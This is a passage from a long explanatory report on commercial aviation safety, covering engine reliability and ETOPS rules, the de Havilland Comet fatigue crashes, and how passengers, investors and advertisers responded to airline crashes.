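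The finding depends heavily on the correction. The researchers had no outside factor that influenced customers' choice of contract without also affecting their engines, so they relied on an assumption about how the unmeasured differences between customers are distributed. The 95% confidence interval is also wide, from 882 to 4,168 hours. The average flight in the data lasted only about 1.2 hours, so the study is weak evidence about engines used on ocean crossings. It is reasonable to think hourly contracts help, but the raw figures alone don't show it.

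### Maintenance based on consequences

Airlines also did their own research on how parts fail. They used to overhaul many parts at fixed ages, assuming that older parts were more likely to break. In 1974 the US Department of Defense commissioned United Airlines to describe the methods that had replaced this practice. The resulting report, *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, by United employees Nowlan and Heap (1978), identified six patterns of failure.

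Routine replacement at a set age would help for only about 11% of the parts studied. The most common pattern, found in 68% of parts, was a high risk of failure just after installation, followed by a steady lower risk. Overhauling such a part on schedule returns it to its riskiest period. AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47* describes the alternative of looking for early signs of failure and acting on them.

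In reliability-centred maintenance, engineers first work out what would happen if a part failed. If a failure would only cost money, they compare the cost of preventing it with the cost of repair, and may let the part run until it breaks. If a failure could kill people, they must find a way to prevent it or have the part redesigned. The first maintenance plan for the Douglas DC-8 listed 339 items for overhaul at fixed ages, while the plan for the later DC-10 listed seven.

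These methods both saved money and improved reliability, which made them easy for airlines to adopt. But looking for early signs of failure works only if mechanics can reliably find them. A crack in an engine disk, the heavy wheel that holds the blades, can be hard to spot before the disk bursts. Makers therefore set a maximum number of flights for each disk, and airlines scrap it at that limit even if it looks sound.

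### Twin-engine flights over the ocean

For decades, US rules required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of an adequate airport, measured at single-engine speed. Airlines therefore needed aircraft with three or four engines to fly direct routes over much of the ocean. Twin-engine aircraft cost less to run, so airlines and manufacturers pressed for a change. According to AOPA's *Turbine Pilot*, supporters argued that newer twin-engine aircraft were safer because they had better technology and stricter maintenance.

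The FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977. In June 1985 it published conditions for flying up to 120 minutes from an airport, which opened routes between the United States and Europe, and in 1988 it raised the maximum to 180 minutes. These rules became known as ETOPS, for extended-range twin-engine operations. Their central measure was the shutdown rate of all the aircraft in the world with the same combination of airframe and engine:

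| Maximum time from an airport | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Equivalent to one shutdown every |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 hours |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 hours |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 hours |

The 120-minute threshold is now in the FAA's *Appendix K*, part of the design rules for airliners. *AMC 20-6 rev. 2*, from the European regulator EASA, uses the 0.01 figure as the target for the longest flights.

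Before approval, an aircraft type normally needed 250,000 engine hours of service. The FAA assessed the cause of each shutdown and drew up a list of corrections. Each airline also needed a year's experience with the aircraft before flying 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at that distance before flying 180 minutes away.

An engine maker that missed the threshold could not sell to airlines that wanted these routes. Car makers often did just enough to meet a crash-test threshold, but engine makers went well beyond theirs. The FAA had considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve, but after 1985 rates fell to 0.01 or lower. ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004.

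The FAA attributes the improvement to better designs and to aggressive maintenance programmes that kept engines under the ETOPS limit, and it says aircraft with three or four engines benefited too. But the agency was judging its own programme, and engines were already becoming more reliable before 1985, which was one reason the industry wanted the rule relaxed. The case still matters for the claim about markets and regulation, because the regulator set the threshold and airlines' demand for ocean routes gave makers a commercial reason to beat it.

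Defense Daily pointed out that the shutdown rate leaves out cases where a crew reduces a troubled engine to idle instead of shutting it down, and that keeping the engine running could let a small fault grow into a dangerous one. It gave no figures for how often this happened.

Airlines were also less keen on precautions against rarer emergencies. A Boeing study found that if a four-engine aircraft with normal fuel reserves suffered a major loss of cabin pressure between about 7 and 12.5 hours into a 16-hour flight, it could not reach its origin or destination, because it would have to fly low, where it burns more fuel. Yet when the FAA proposed extending ETOPS rules to aircraft with more than two engines, their operators and manufacturers objected that 35 years of experience showed such rules were unnecessary. The FAA went ahead for passenger flights, but exempted cargo flights by these aircraft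 from most of the rule because it could not justify the cost.

### The chance of losing both engines

After one engine fails, a twin-engine aircraft depends on the other until it lands. EASA gives a formula for the probability *p*, per hour of flight, that both engines fail for unrelated reasons:

*p* = 2 × *C* × (*T* − *t*) × *M* × *t* / *T*

*T* is the length of the flight in hours and *t* is the length of the diversion. *C* is the shutdown rate in cruise, which EASA takes as half the overall rate. *M* is the shutdown rate for the remaining engine while it works harder on its own, which EASA takes as twice the overall rate. The formula includes a 2 because either engine can fail first.

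For an eight-hour flight with a three-hour diversion, the formula gives:

| Event | Overall rate of 0.02 | Overall rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One engine fails in the five hours before the diversion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| The other engine fails during the diversion | 1 in 8,333 | 1 in 16,667 |
| Both happen on one flight | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 333 million |
| Both happen, per billion flight hours | 1.5 | 0.4 |

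EASA's target for diversions of up to 180 minutes is no more than 3 per billion flight hours, so both rates meet it. Halving the shutdown rate cuts the risk to a quarter because the formula multiplies two failure rates.

That multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Engines on the same aircraft share a design, a fuel supply, the weather and often mechanics. Suppose one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine before the aircraft lands. At the 0.02 rate, shared causes would then stop both engines on one flight in 10 million, about eight times as often as unrelated causes would.

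Defense Daily published a similar calculation by Pierre Sprey, a statistician, who concluded that shared causes made a double failure 1,668 times as likely. His inputs give a ratio of about 17, so he seems to have put the decimal point two places off. His argument still holds, since even very rare shared causes produce more double failures than coincidence does.

A single cause can affect both engines. In December 1999 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 lost oil from both engines hours into a flight. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic because of a leak the crew did not know about, and glided to a landing in the Azores. EASA says that accidents involving engines result mainly from shared causes, crew mistakes and engine parts flying out through the casing. The shutdown rate that makers competed to improve therefore measures a type of failure that causes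 few of these accidents.

### Burst rotors and thrown blades

Engineers call a failure uncontained when broken parts escape through the engine's casing. An uncontained failure counts the same in the shutdown rate as a precautionary shutdown for low oil pressure.

To get type certification, the aviation authority's approval of a design before it enters service, an engine maker must break off a fan blade at full speed in a test. The casing must hold the debris, and the engine must not catch fire or break its mountings during the next 15 seconds. No practical casing could stop a large piece of a disk, which carries far more energy than a blade. Makers must therefore show that a disk is extremely unlikely to burst, and aircraft designers must limit the damage if one does.

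On 19 July 1989, the fan disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa. Fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, which the crew needed to move the control surfaces. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the other two engines and crash-landed at Sioux City. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the burst to a manufacturing flaw in the disk's titanium, which had slowly grown into a crack that United's inspectors missed. The disk had made 15,503 flights, within its limit of 18,000. United's staff had written the standard work on reliability, so lack of expertise does not explain the accident.

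On 17 April 2018, a fan blade broke off in an engine on Southwest Airlines flight 1380, a Boeing 737. The blade hit the engine casing at a point where the blow broke up the fan cowl, the outer cover around the engine, and a piece of the cowl broke a cabin window. One passenger died. The engine design had passed its containment test, but engineers had not known how vulnerable the cowl was to a blade hitting the casing at that point.

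Southwest had suffered a similar blade failure in 2016. The engine's maker then recommended ultrasonic inspections, and in 2017 the FAA proposed to require them. Southwest objected to a suggestion to shorten the inspection deadline from 18 months to 12. The FAA ordered urgent inspections three days after the passenger's death. Southwest was a well-informed buyer and had already seen this kind of failure, but it still weighed the cost of inspections against a risk that looked remote.

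In 2010 a Rolls-Royce engine on a Qantas aircraft blew apart in flight. Everyone on board survived, but Guajardo and colleagues report that the shares of both companies fell by roughly 10% in the following days and weeks.

The cost to Pratt & Whitney, an American engine maker, was much larger. It makes some disks by compacting metal powder, and from late 2015 to 2021 some of the powder contained tiny impurities that could start cracks early. In December 2022 a rotor in one of its engines broke apart during an Airbus A320neo's takeoff, and the crew stopped on the runway. In September 2023 Pratt & Whitney's parent company, RTX, announced that airlines would have to remove 600 to 700 more engines than planned by 2026, leaving an average of 350 aircraft on the ground from 2024 to 2026. RTX estimated the total cost at $6–7 billion and expected to pay about half, with its partners in the engine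 programme paying the rest.

Much of that money compensated airlines for aircraft they could not fly. Their bargaining power therefore made a rare risk very expensive before anyone died, which gives engine makers a strong reason to check their powder. But the defect went unnoticed for years because a weakened disk runs normally until a crack grows, and the airlines' excellent records of everyday faults could not be used to detect it.

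### How anyone can know an engine is safe

Regulators want some aircraft failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test would need three billion hours without a failure to support that figure with 95% confidence. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log that many hours.

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, argues that tests and calculations cannot prove such reliability, because engineers must first decide which conditions matter and can be wrong for good reasons. Some accidents therefore happen even when everyone has acted sensibly on the best knowledge available. Flight 1380 fits his argument because the containment test was demanding but did not reproduce the impact that mattered.

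Downer attributes the safety of airliners to long experience in service. Airlines fly an enormous number of hours, investigators study the accidents, and manufacturers change their designs slowly, so lessons from old aircraft still apply to new ones. If he is right, a maker of a new and rarely used technology cannot claim the same reliability by copying aviation's tests and paperwork.

In a 1978 companion to Nowlan and Heap's report, the mathematician Howard Resnikoff raised a related difficulty. Maintenance planners most need data on the failures they must never allow to happen. Even long service does not reveal every weakness. Engine disks had been flying for decades before the Sioux City crash.

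The Boeing 777 is a partial answer to Downer. In 1994 the special conditions in the FAA's *Airworthiness standards* allowed Boeing to seek approval for 180-minute flights before the aircraft had carried any passengers, with extra analysis and testing in place of the usual service record. For engines approved this way, EASA recommends a test of 3,000 simulated flights and three full-length diversions, all with the rotors deliberately unbalanced to cause vibration.

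The 777 then flew for more than 12 years before an accident destroyed one, so tests can replace some service experience. But Boeing also had to show that the new aircraft was free of the design flaws that decades of flying had revealed in earlier ones. The accident, at Heathrow in January 2008, had a single cause that affected both engines and that the tests had not revealed. Ice in the fuel system restricted the flow to the engines shortly before landing, and the aircraft came down short of the runway. Everyone on board survived.

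## The de Havilland Comet

The Comet was the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. De Havilland, its British maker, tested the cabin well beyond the legal requirement before selling the aircraft. Two Comets nevertheless broke up in flight in 1954, killing everyone on board, and de Havilland lost a lead of several years over its American rivals.

### The lead in 1952

*The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (Withey, 2019) recounts that after the Second World War, American manufacturers sold purpose-built propeller airliners, while British firms offered modified wartime transports. De Havilland, which had experience with jet fighters, decided to build a jet airliner instead and began design work in September 1946. In January 1947, two and a half years before the prototype flew, the state airline BOAC and the British government agreed to buy the aircraft.

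The Comet began passenger flights between London and Johannesburg on 2 May 1952. It carried 36 passengers at 490 mph and cruised at about twice the height of other airliners. In April 1953 it began flying from London to Tokyo in a day and a half, which halved the previous time, and Withey reports that 89% of the seats were full. Neither Boeing nor Douglas had yet flown a jet airliner. Several foreign airlines ordered Comets, and in October 1952 Pan American ordered three of a larger model that de Havilland was planning.

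Jet engines are more efficient at high altitude, but passengers there need a pressurised cabin. The pressure inside the Comet's cabin exceeded that outside by 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi), about 50% more than usual. The early engines were weak, so de Havilland had to keep the structure light. Most of the cabin's metal skin was 0.71 mm thick.

### Two losses and the decision between them

On 10 January 1954, about 20 minutes after leaving Rome, a Comet registered as G-ALYP broke up at around 27,000 feet and fell into the sea near Elba. Its last radio message had stopped mid-sentence. All 35 people on board died.

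BOAC suspended its Comet passenger flights at once, although the government did not withdraw the aircraft's certificate. A committee from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board (ARB), which set British airworthiness rules, listed possible causes and recommended modifications to address them. It considered fire the most likely cause. It also had steel plate fitted around the engines in case a turbine blade broke, though no engine of that type had ever lost one. Its only recommendation about fatigue concerned the wings, because de Havilland's tests seemed to have ruled out fatigue in the cabin.

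The ARB and a separate safety board advised the minister to let the Comet fly again, while admitting that nobody had found the cause. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples while flying from Rome to Cairo, killing all 21 people on board. BOAC stopped its Comet flights again, and this time the government withdrew the certificate.

Lord Cohen, the judge who led the public inquiry, blamed nobody for the decision to resume Comet flights. In the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), he explained that authorities did not normally ground a whole type after one unexplained accident, and that experts had dealt with every danger they could think of. Regulators faced a similar choice after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018. Once investigators decided to test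 a whole Comet cabin, they found the weakness in about ten weeks.

### How metal fatigue works

Metal fatigue occurs when a repeated load cracks and eventually breaks a part that could hold a larger steady load. Bending a paper clip back and forth until it snaps is a familiar example. Each flight loads a pressurised aircraft's cabin once, stretching it during the climb and relaxing it during the descent.

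Engineers had studied fatigue for about a century. According to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, the government's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing *No Highway*, a Nevil Shute novel in which a scientist predicts that fatigue will bring down an airliner. But until about the middle of 1952, British experts had not realised that pressure cabins needed special precautions against fatigue. They worried more about wings, which gusts bend many times on every flight.

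Paul Paris and Fazil Erdogan published a formula in 1963 that describes how fast a crack grows:

d*a*/d*N* = *A* × (Δ*K*)^*m*, where Δ*K* = Δ*σ* × √(π*a*)

Here *a* is the length of the crack, *N* is the number of times the load has been applied and removed, and Δ*σ* is the change in stress each time. *A* and *m* depend on the material. Using 1950s tests on Comet cabins, Withey calculated that *m* was 5 for their aluminium alloy, so increasing Δ*σ* by half makes a crack grow about 7.6 times as fast (1.5^5).

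Longer cracks also grow faster. If the stress is the same all along the crack's path, the formula implies that the crack takes about 65% of the flights before failure to double its original length. A crack that starts at a tenth of a millimetre would therefore be extremely hard to find for most of its life.

### The water-tank test

On 18 April 1954 Sir Arnold Hall, director of the government's Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE) at Farnborough, decided to test a complete cabin. His staff used G-ALYU, a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. They put the cabin in a tank, filled both with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight. Water hardly compresses, so a failure would do little damage. With air, a burst cabin would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb. Hydraulic rams bent the wings to imitate gusts, and each simulated two-hour flight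 took about five minutes.

The cabin failed after 1,830 simulated flights, which brought its total to 3,060, when a crack spread from the corner of an escape-hatch window. Percy Walker, head of the RAE's structures department, thought that total might equal about 2,500 flights in service, because the test left out loads such as engine vibration. De Havilland had expected the cabin to last for 10,000 flights.

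| Comet cabin | Pressurised flights or test loadings before failure |
|---|---|
| Naples aircraft (cause not proven) | 900 |
| Elba aircraft | 1,290 |
| RAE tank test | 3,060 |
| De Havilland's own test section | about 18,000 |

Walter Tye, the ARB's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced. He thought it improbable that two other cabins had failed at around 1,000 flights if 3,000 was a typical life. Walker replied that the lives of supposedly identical structures under high stress can vary by a factor of at least nine, and the lives of these three cabins varied by a factor of just over three. The N.Z. Press Association's *Comet Inquiry* quotes his view that the flying life of the Comet's cabins would be "very short indeed".

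Wreckage from Elba supported Walker's view. Paint marks showed that pieces of the cabin had hit the wings while the wings were still whole, so the cabin had failed first. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the roof with signs of fatigue at a bolt hole, beside a window that covered a radio aerial. Cohen accepted fatigue as the cause of the Elba accident. The Naples wreckage lay too deep to recover, so he concluded only that the cause might have been the same.

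### Why de Havilland's own tests misled it

British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times its working pressure without permanent damage. De Havilland tested two large sections to twice the working pressure. Its engineers and the ARB believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue in service. De Havilland also loaded the front section 2,000 times to slightly more than working pressure.

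In 1953, after the ARB proposed fatigue tests for cabins, de Havilland put the same front section through about 16,000 more loadings, until it cracked at the corner of a window. At the time, no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the result looked reassuring.

But the earlier overload had strengthened the section exactly where cracks would begin. The RAE later estimated that the working pressure produced a stress of about 43,000 psi at the edge of a window, while the alloy broke at about 65,000 psi. The following simplified example assumes that the metal stretches permanently at 60,000 psi:

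1. At twice the working pressure, the stress at the corner should reach 86,000 psi. The metal there stretches instead and carries only 60,000 psi.
2. When engineers release the pressure, the surrounding metal springs back and squeezes the stretched spot. The stress falls by 86,000 psi, which leaves the spot under 26,000 psi of compression.
3. The next time the cabin reaches working pressure, the stress rises by 43,000 psi, but only to 17,000 psi of tension.

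Tension opens a crack and makes it grow, so the overloaded section lasted much longer than a new cabin would. The tests on Comets in service went only to 1⅓ times the working pressure. In this example, that would produce about 57,000 psi, too little to have the same effect.

The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* calls the reuse of the section the "significant misstep". De Havilland's chief structural engineer told the inquiry that he knew an overload could lengthen the section's life, but thought the margin was large enough to cover this effect. Cohen considered that judgment reasonable given what engineers knew in 1953.

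The margin was smaller than it looked for other reasons too. If fatigue lives vary by a factor of nine, a section that lasts 18,000 loadings may be one of the strongest, and the weakest could fail at 2,000. The ARB had proposed 15,000 loadings at 1¼ times the working pressure to allow for this variation, but de Havilland used roughly the working pressure. By Withey's estimate of *m*, cracks would have grown about three times as fast at the higher pressure. The stiff bulkheads closing the ends of the test section may also have changed the stress around its windows.

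IMechE's *Testing the Comet*, a letter in the British mechanical engineers' magazine, defends the designers against a critic who said they could not design a simple pressure vessel. It points out that their tests went beyond what the rules required, and that the rules were still changing. This is a fair reply, but it defends their diligence better than their reading of the 1953 result.

### Windows, rivets and small cracks

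The accidents are popularly blamed on the Comet's square windows. Stress builds up at sharp corners, and the FAA treats the squarish shape as the source of the weakness. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* objects that neither known failure began at an ordinary passenger window. The Elba aircraft failed at the aerial window in the roof, and G-ALYU at the escape hatch. However, De Havilland's test section did crack at a cabin window, and all these openings concentrated stress in the same way.

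Withey puts more weight on how de Havilland made the cabin. Workers pushed rivets through the thin skin, which could crack the metal around the holes. When inspectors found such cracks, workers drilled a small hole at each end to stop them spreading, but some cracks grew past these holes. In an earlier analysis, *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I*, Withey (1997) estimated that the fatal crack in the Elba aircraft grew from a flaw about a tenth of a millimetre long. He later calculated that the cabin should have lasted 1,272 flights, close to the 1,290 it made. The method is probably less accurate than this match suggests, because cabins varied so much and he had to estimate the size of the flaw.

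The two explanations are compatible. A metallurgist told the inquiry that the stress near the windows was so high that a minor flaw could start a crack, and that lower stress would have made such flaws tolerable. De Havilland could not have eliminated every tiny flaw, so it was more reliable to reduce the stress, which the company did with thicker skin and redesigned windows.

### What the accidents cost de Havilland

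The strengthened Comet 1 was too heavy to make money as an airliner. Airlines cancelled their orders for the Comet 2, which went to the Royal Air Force, and de Havilland built only one Comet 3. The much-improved Comet 4 did not enter service until 4 October 1958, when BOAC used it for the first transatlantic jet passenger service. Pan American began flying the Boeing 707 across the Atlantic on 26 October.

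De Havilland built 77 Comet 4s, according to Aerossurance, and 114 Comets of all types. Boeing sold more than 800 707s. Hawker Siddeley, a larger British aircraft group, took over de Havilland around 1960 and fully absorbed it in 1963. The British government was pressing aircraft companies to merge at the time, so the Comet was not the only reason for the takeover.

The Comet might have lost to the 707 even without the accidents. The first model could fly only 1,750 miles, about half the distance from London to New York, and had 36 seats. The later Comet 4 still carried far fewer passengers than the 707 and flew more slowly. Boeing flew its jet prototype in July 1954, three months after the Naples crash, so it had started work long before the crash. In October 1955 Pan American ordered 45 jets from Boeing and Douglas.

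Because of the accidents, de Havilland probably lost a few years in which it could have sold jets almost without competition. Nobody can say how many Comets airlines would have bought in those years. The Comet's size and range limited later sales.

### Knowledge and incentives

De Havilland had strong commercial reasons to prevent these accidents, because its reputation and its lead depended on one aircraft. It paid for tests that no rule required. This was marketable safety research on a rare catastrophic risk, which counts against the idea that firms leave such risks to regulators. The research failed largely because the engineers misunderstood their test results.

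The regulator, the ARB, shared the mistaken belief about overload tests, and its official standard was less demanding than de Havilland's. Its council had equal numbers of members from aircraft makers, airlines and insurers, so it was not a fully independent source of expertise. The airlines could not have learned of the danger from experience in 1953, because every Comet was still too young. The rule of three assumes that the risk stays the same with each use, but the risk of fatigue rises with age.

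Incentives still mattered. De Havilland needed a light structure to make the aircraft profitable, which left less room for error in its stress estimates. It could also have put more strain gauges, which measure how much metal stretches, near the corners of the windows. Cohen did not blame the company for this, because it had followed the good engineering practice of the time. But he recommended wider use of strain gauges and urged manufacturers to make full use of the government's research facilities.

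### What regulators and rivals learned

By November 1954 the ARB had decided to require tank tests on complete cabins, and it wanted at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported similar advice from a witness, who recommended sacrificing one complete aircraft of every new design to find its safe life. In July 1956 a revised British rule required the fatigue test to use a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests, a requirement de Havilland's 1953 test would not have met.

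De Havilland published what it had learned and discussed it with British and foreign organisations, including ones that could help its competitors. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2015) credit the Comet accidents with making the industry aware that airframes have a limited fatigue life and that fail-safe design matters.

The Comet was a safe-life design, meaning engineers estimated how long each critical part would last and planned to repair or replace it before then. A fail-safe structure has other parts that can carry the load if one breaks, and features that stop a crack or turn it aside. These can make an aircraft heavier and more complicated, but its safety does not depend on predicting exactly when a part will fail. The FAA says Boeing used the fail-safe approach for the 707, and Boeing promoted the design in a confidential technical marketing film. Airlines' engineers could examine how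 the structure worked, although airlines could not test the claim by flying a few 707s.

Later rules combined the two approaches into damage tolerance, which requires an aircraft to stay safe with specified damage until the next inspection. Fatigue continued to cause accidents, and the FAA regards the Comet crashes as precursors of fuselage failures years later.

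## Passengers, airline advertising and the industry's request for regulation

An airline buying a jet can send engineers to study its structure and can log every fault once the aircraft is in service. Passengers can do neither, and airlines seldom tell them much about safety, largely because of the fear of flying. That fear was also one reason American aviation firms asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s.

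### Safety in airline advertisements

Early passengers had good reason to be afraid. Crashes killed 61 people in the United States in 1929, about one for every million passenger miles, according to *Why safety isn't safe*, a blog article on airline marketing by Fly the Branded Skies. In surveys that a marketing professor cited in 1942, fear was the main reason people didn't fly, with cost a distant second.

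*Commercial pacification*, by the historian Richard Popp, examines how advertisers tried to calm the fear of flying between the 1920s and the 1970s. He found that by the 1930s airlines followed unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because any of these might make a reader think of a crash. This summary of Popp's work comes from *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026), which compares airline marketing with the safety claims of the AI developer Anthropic.

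*Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads* (Linshi, 2015) reports, however, that the word "safety" often appeared in airline advertisements of the 1920s and 1930s. The two accounts are compatible because a general promise that flying was safe helped every airline, while a picture of a mountain or a comparison with a rival could hurt them all.

Time described one such comparison in the late 1930s. American Airlines advertised a "Low-Level" southern route to California a few weeks after a United aircraft had crashed in the mountains. United's president took this as a claim that American was safer and paid for an advertisement saying United flew over fewer miles of mountains. Airlines normally avoided such quarrels because a customer who heard that one route was risky might take a train. The two presidents settled the matter over dinner, and Time expected American to go back to advertising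 speed, comfort and hostesses.

In the 1980s, when hijackers and bombers threatened transatlantic flights, Pan Am ran advertisements to reassure passengers. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, told Linshi that Pan Am had advertised itself as "not only the safest, but also the most secure", and that the bombing persuaded airlines to stop boasting about safety.

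Winn's account is too simple. The taboo was decades old by then, and some airlines broke it after Lockerbie. In 1991 the head of American Airlines said that his company had already sketched a commercial and was ready to compete on safety if the FAA would publish figures for each airline. In the mid-1990s Kiwi, a small carrier, advertised its "perfect safety record" after a crash at ValuJet, another discount airline. The FAA later shut Kiwi down for safety violations. Passengers may reasonably be suspicious of an airline that brings up safety.

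Airlines now tend to hint at safety by showing pilots or mentioning experience. Avoiding safety comparisons with rivals may also help airlines learn from each other, because an airline that won customers by being safer would have a reason to keep its lessons to itself. In 1997 companies, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which decided that airlines would share safety data and not compete on safety, according to Higgins's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*. The habit of avoiding comparisons is sixty years older than that agreement, but the agreement helps to preserve it.

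### What a passenger can know

Mainstream airlines in the same region have statistically indistinguishable safety records, although economic theory predicts that they would differ. A safer, more expensive airline and a riskier, cheaper one would compete less on price, and both could earn more. Savage's main explanation, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, is that passengers would not notice a safer airline and so would not pay its higher fares.

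Savage cites estimates by the statistician Arnold Barnett that the risk of dying on a flight from 2000 to 2007 was about 1 in 14 million on airlines from rich countries. At that rate, a person who took one flight every day would fly for about 38,000 years, on average, before dying in a crash. The risk was about 1 in 2 million on airlines from newly industrialised countries and 1 in 800,000 on airlines from the rest of the developing world. Passengers on some international routes can therefore choose between airlines with quite different risks, but Savage lists whether they take this into account as a question for future research.

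A plane crash is a rare catastrophic risk that people think about a great deal. Psychologists who asked people to rate 30 common risks in 1978 found that commercial flying aroused the most dread. According to figures in *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), the *New York Times* ran 51 front-page stories about the dangers of commercial jets in the year to September 1989, or 138 for every 1,000 deaths, compared with 0.02 for cancer. Passengers know that planes can crash, but can't tell which airline is more likely to have a crash.

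### What passengers did after crashes

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed at Chicago and killed 273 people, and the FAA then grounded the type. Arnold Barnett and Anthony LoFaso, in *After the Crash* (1983), compared the DC-10's share of traffic on 18 routes in the six months before the crash and the six months after. They found no systematic change. They had no data on fares, so they could not rule out that airlines kept their passengers by cutting prices.

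*The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) examines travel agents' bookings on 14 routes after the 1989 crash. In the first two weeks, about a third of the passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it. Eight weeks after the crash, bookings were within 10% of their old level. Airlines did not seem to have lowered fares, which suggests that price cuts were not the reason for the recovery.

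Passengers' reactions to the airline itself are harder to measure. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared each airline's traffic after a crash with an estimate of what it would have been without the crash. It found virtually no effect up to 1977, while the US government controlled fares and routes. For 13 crashes from 1978 to 1985, it estimated that the airline lost the equivalent of 10–15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, but this result was only marginally significant.

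A study of Taiwan from 1981 to 1999, which Savage summarises, found a bigger reaction. After an accident, an airline lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for an average of two and a half months, and its rivals temporarily lost about 5%. In the United States, Borenstein and Zimmerman found no clear change in rivals' traffic, except perhaps a 1% gain for one month after the eight largest crashes.

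This disagreement matters for whether airlines have a shared interest in safety. Suppose five airlines of equal size serve a market and the Taiwanese figures apply. The four rivals together carry four times as many passengers as the airline that crashed, so their 5% loss equals 20% of its traffic, nearly as much as its own 22% loss. An airline that considered only its own sales would ignore almost half of the business lost after a crash. On the American figures, it would ignore little or nothing.

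### What investors did

Researchers have also used share prices to estimate the cost of a crash. An event study compares a company's share price after an event with the movement one would have expected from the market as a whole. The difference is an estimate of the future profits that investors think the company has lost. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, separated crashes caused by pilot error from those where the airline was not at fault. Rose converted the losses in both studies to 1990 dollars:

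| Study | Fatal crashes | Fall in share value | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borenstein and Zimmerman | 62 with passengers on board, 1962–85 | 1.3% in one day, 1.5% in two | $12 million |
| Mitchell and Maloney | 34 caused by pilot error, 1964–87 | 1.6% in one day, 2.3% in two | $22–31 million |
| Mitchell and Maloney | 22 where the airline was not at fault | About half as large, and imprecise | Not clearly different from zero |

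Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish airlines only for crashes that are their fault. Rose doubted this, because a statistical test could not rule out that both groups of crashes had the same effect. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large price movements after crashes but thought they came from short-term trading in airline shares, which gives managers no direct reason to improve safety.

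Borenstein and Zimmerman's results are also hard to reconcile with each other. The traffic lost after the 13 later crashes in their sample implies an average revenue loss of more than $100 million, far more than the fall in share value. Airlines save little in the short run by carrying fewer people, so lower costs would explain little of the gap. Share value also did not fall more after crashes with bigger revenue losses. The sample is small, so the traffic estimate may be wrong.

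Whichever figure is right, investors' losses were small compared with the harm. If a crash killed 100 people, a loss of $12 million would be $120,000 per death. Ford's memo on fuel leaks valued a life at $200,000 in the early 1970s, when a dollar bought much more. Airlines insure their aircraft and their liability to victims, so insurers bear most of the direct cost, but they recover some of it by raising premiums. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that the increase after a pilot-error crash cost the airline about $10 million, a third to a half of its lost share value.

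### Why a small penalty is hard to interpret

A weak reaction to a crash could mean that passengers do not hold the airline responsible. Rose points out that it could also mean that airlines take care to protect their reputations, because they know customers would abandon a careless company, and that the crashes that still happen are mostly bad luck.

For example, suppose that a careful airline has one fatal crash in 5 million flights, a careless one has three, and a passenger thinks that 10% of airlines are careless. After a crash, the chance that the airline is careless rises to 25%:

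(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.25

After one crash, the passenger's estimate of the airline's crash rate rises from 1.2 to 1.5 per 5 million flights, an added risk of about 1 in 17 million per flight. A well-informed passenger might not pay even a few dollars to avoid that risk. A second crash soon afterwards would be much stronger evidence of a high crash rate, which may be how an airline becomes notorious.

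Manufacturers' share losses after crashes are also hard to interpret. The maker of the DC-10, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its share value in the four days after the Chicago crash and another 10% when the FAA withdrew the aircraft's certificate. Grounding a fleet costs its owners money even if no passenger is afraid, and it could have forced the company into expensive redesigns, so these losses may not prove that the market punishes unsafe products, as some researchers concluded. Airlines that flew DC-10s lost 2.9% of their value after the grounding, while those that did not were unaffected. After the Sioux City crash, when the FAA did not ground the DC-10, McDonnell Douglas shares moved with the market. Airlines had reacted more strongly to the Comet, cancelling their orders. All these studies predate the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

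### Profits and small airlines

An airline that cuts maintenance or training saves money immediately, while any resulting crash may be years away. If the airline is close to bankruptcy, it may not expect to still be in business to pay for the crash. Shavell described this problem with injurers who cannot pay for the harm they cause.

In a 1990 study of 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986, Rose found that airlines with higher profits tended to have fewer accidents the following year. An increase in operating margin from 5% to 10% was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest among small and mid-sized airlines and may not have existed among the largest. A later study of 30 airlines from 1980 to 2002 found a similar pattern.

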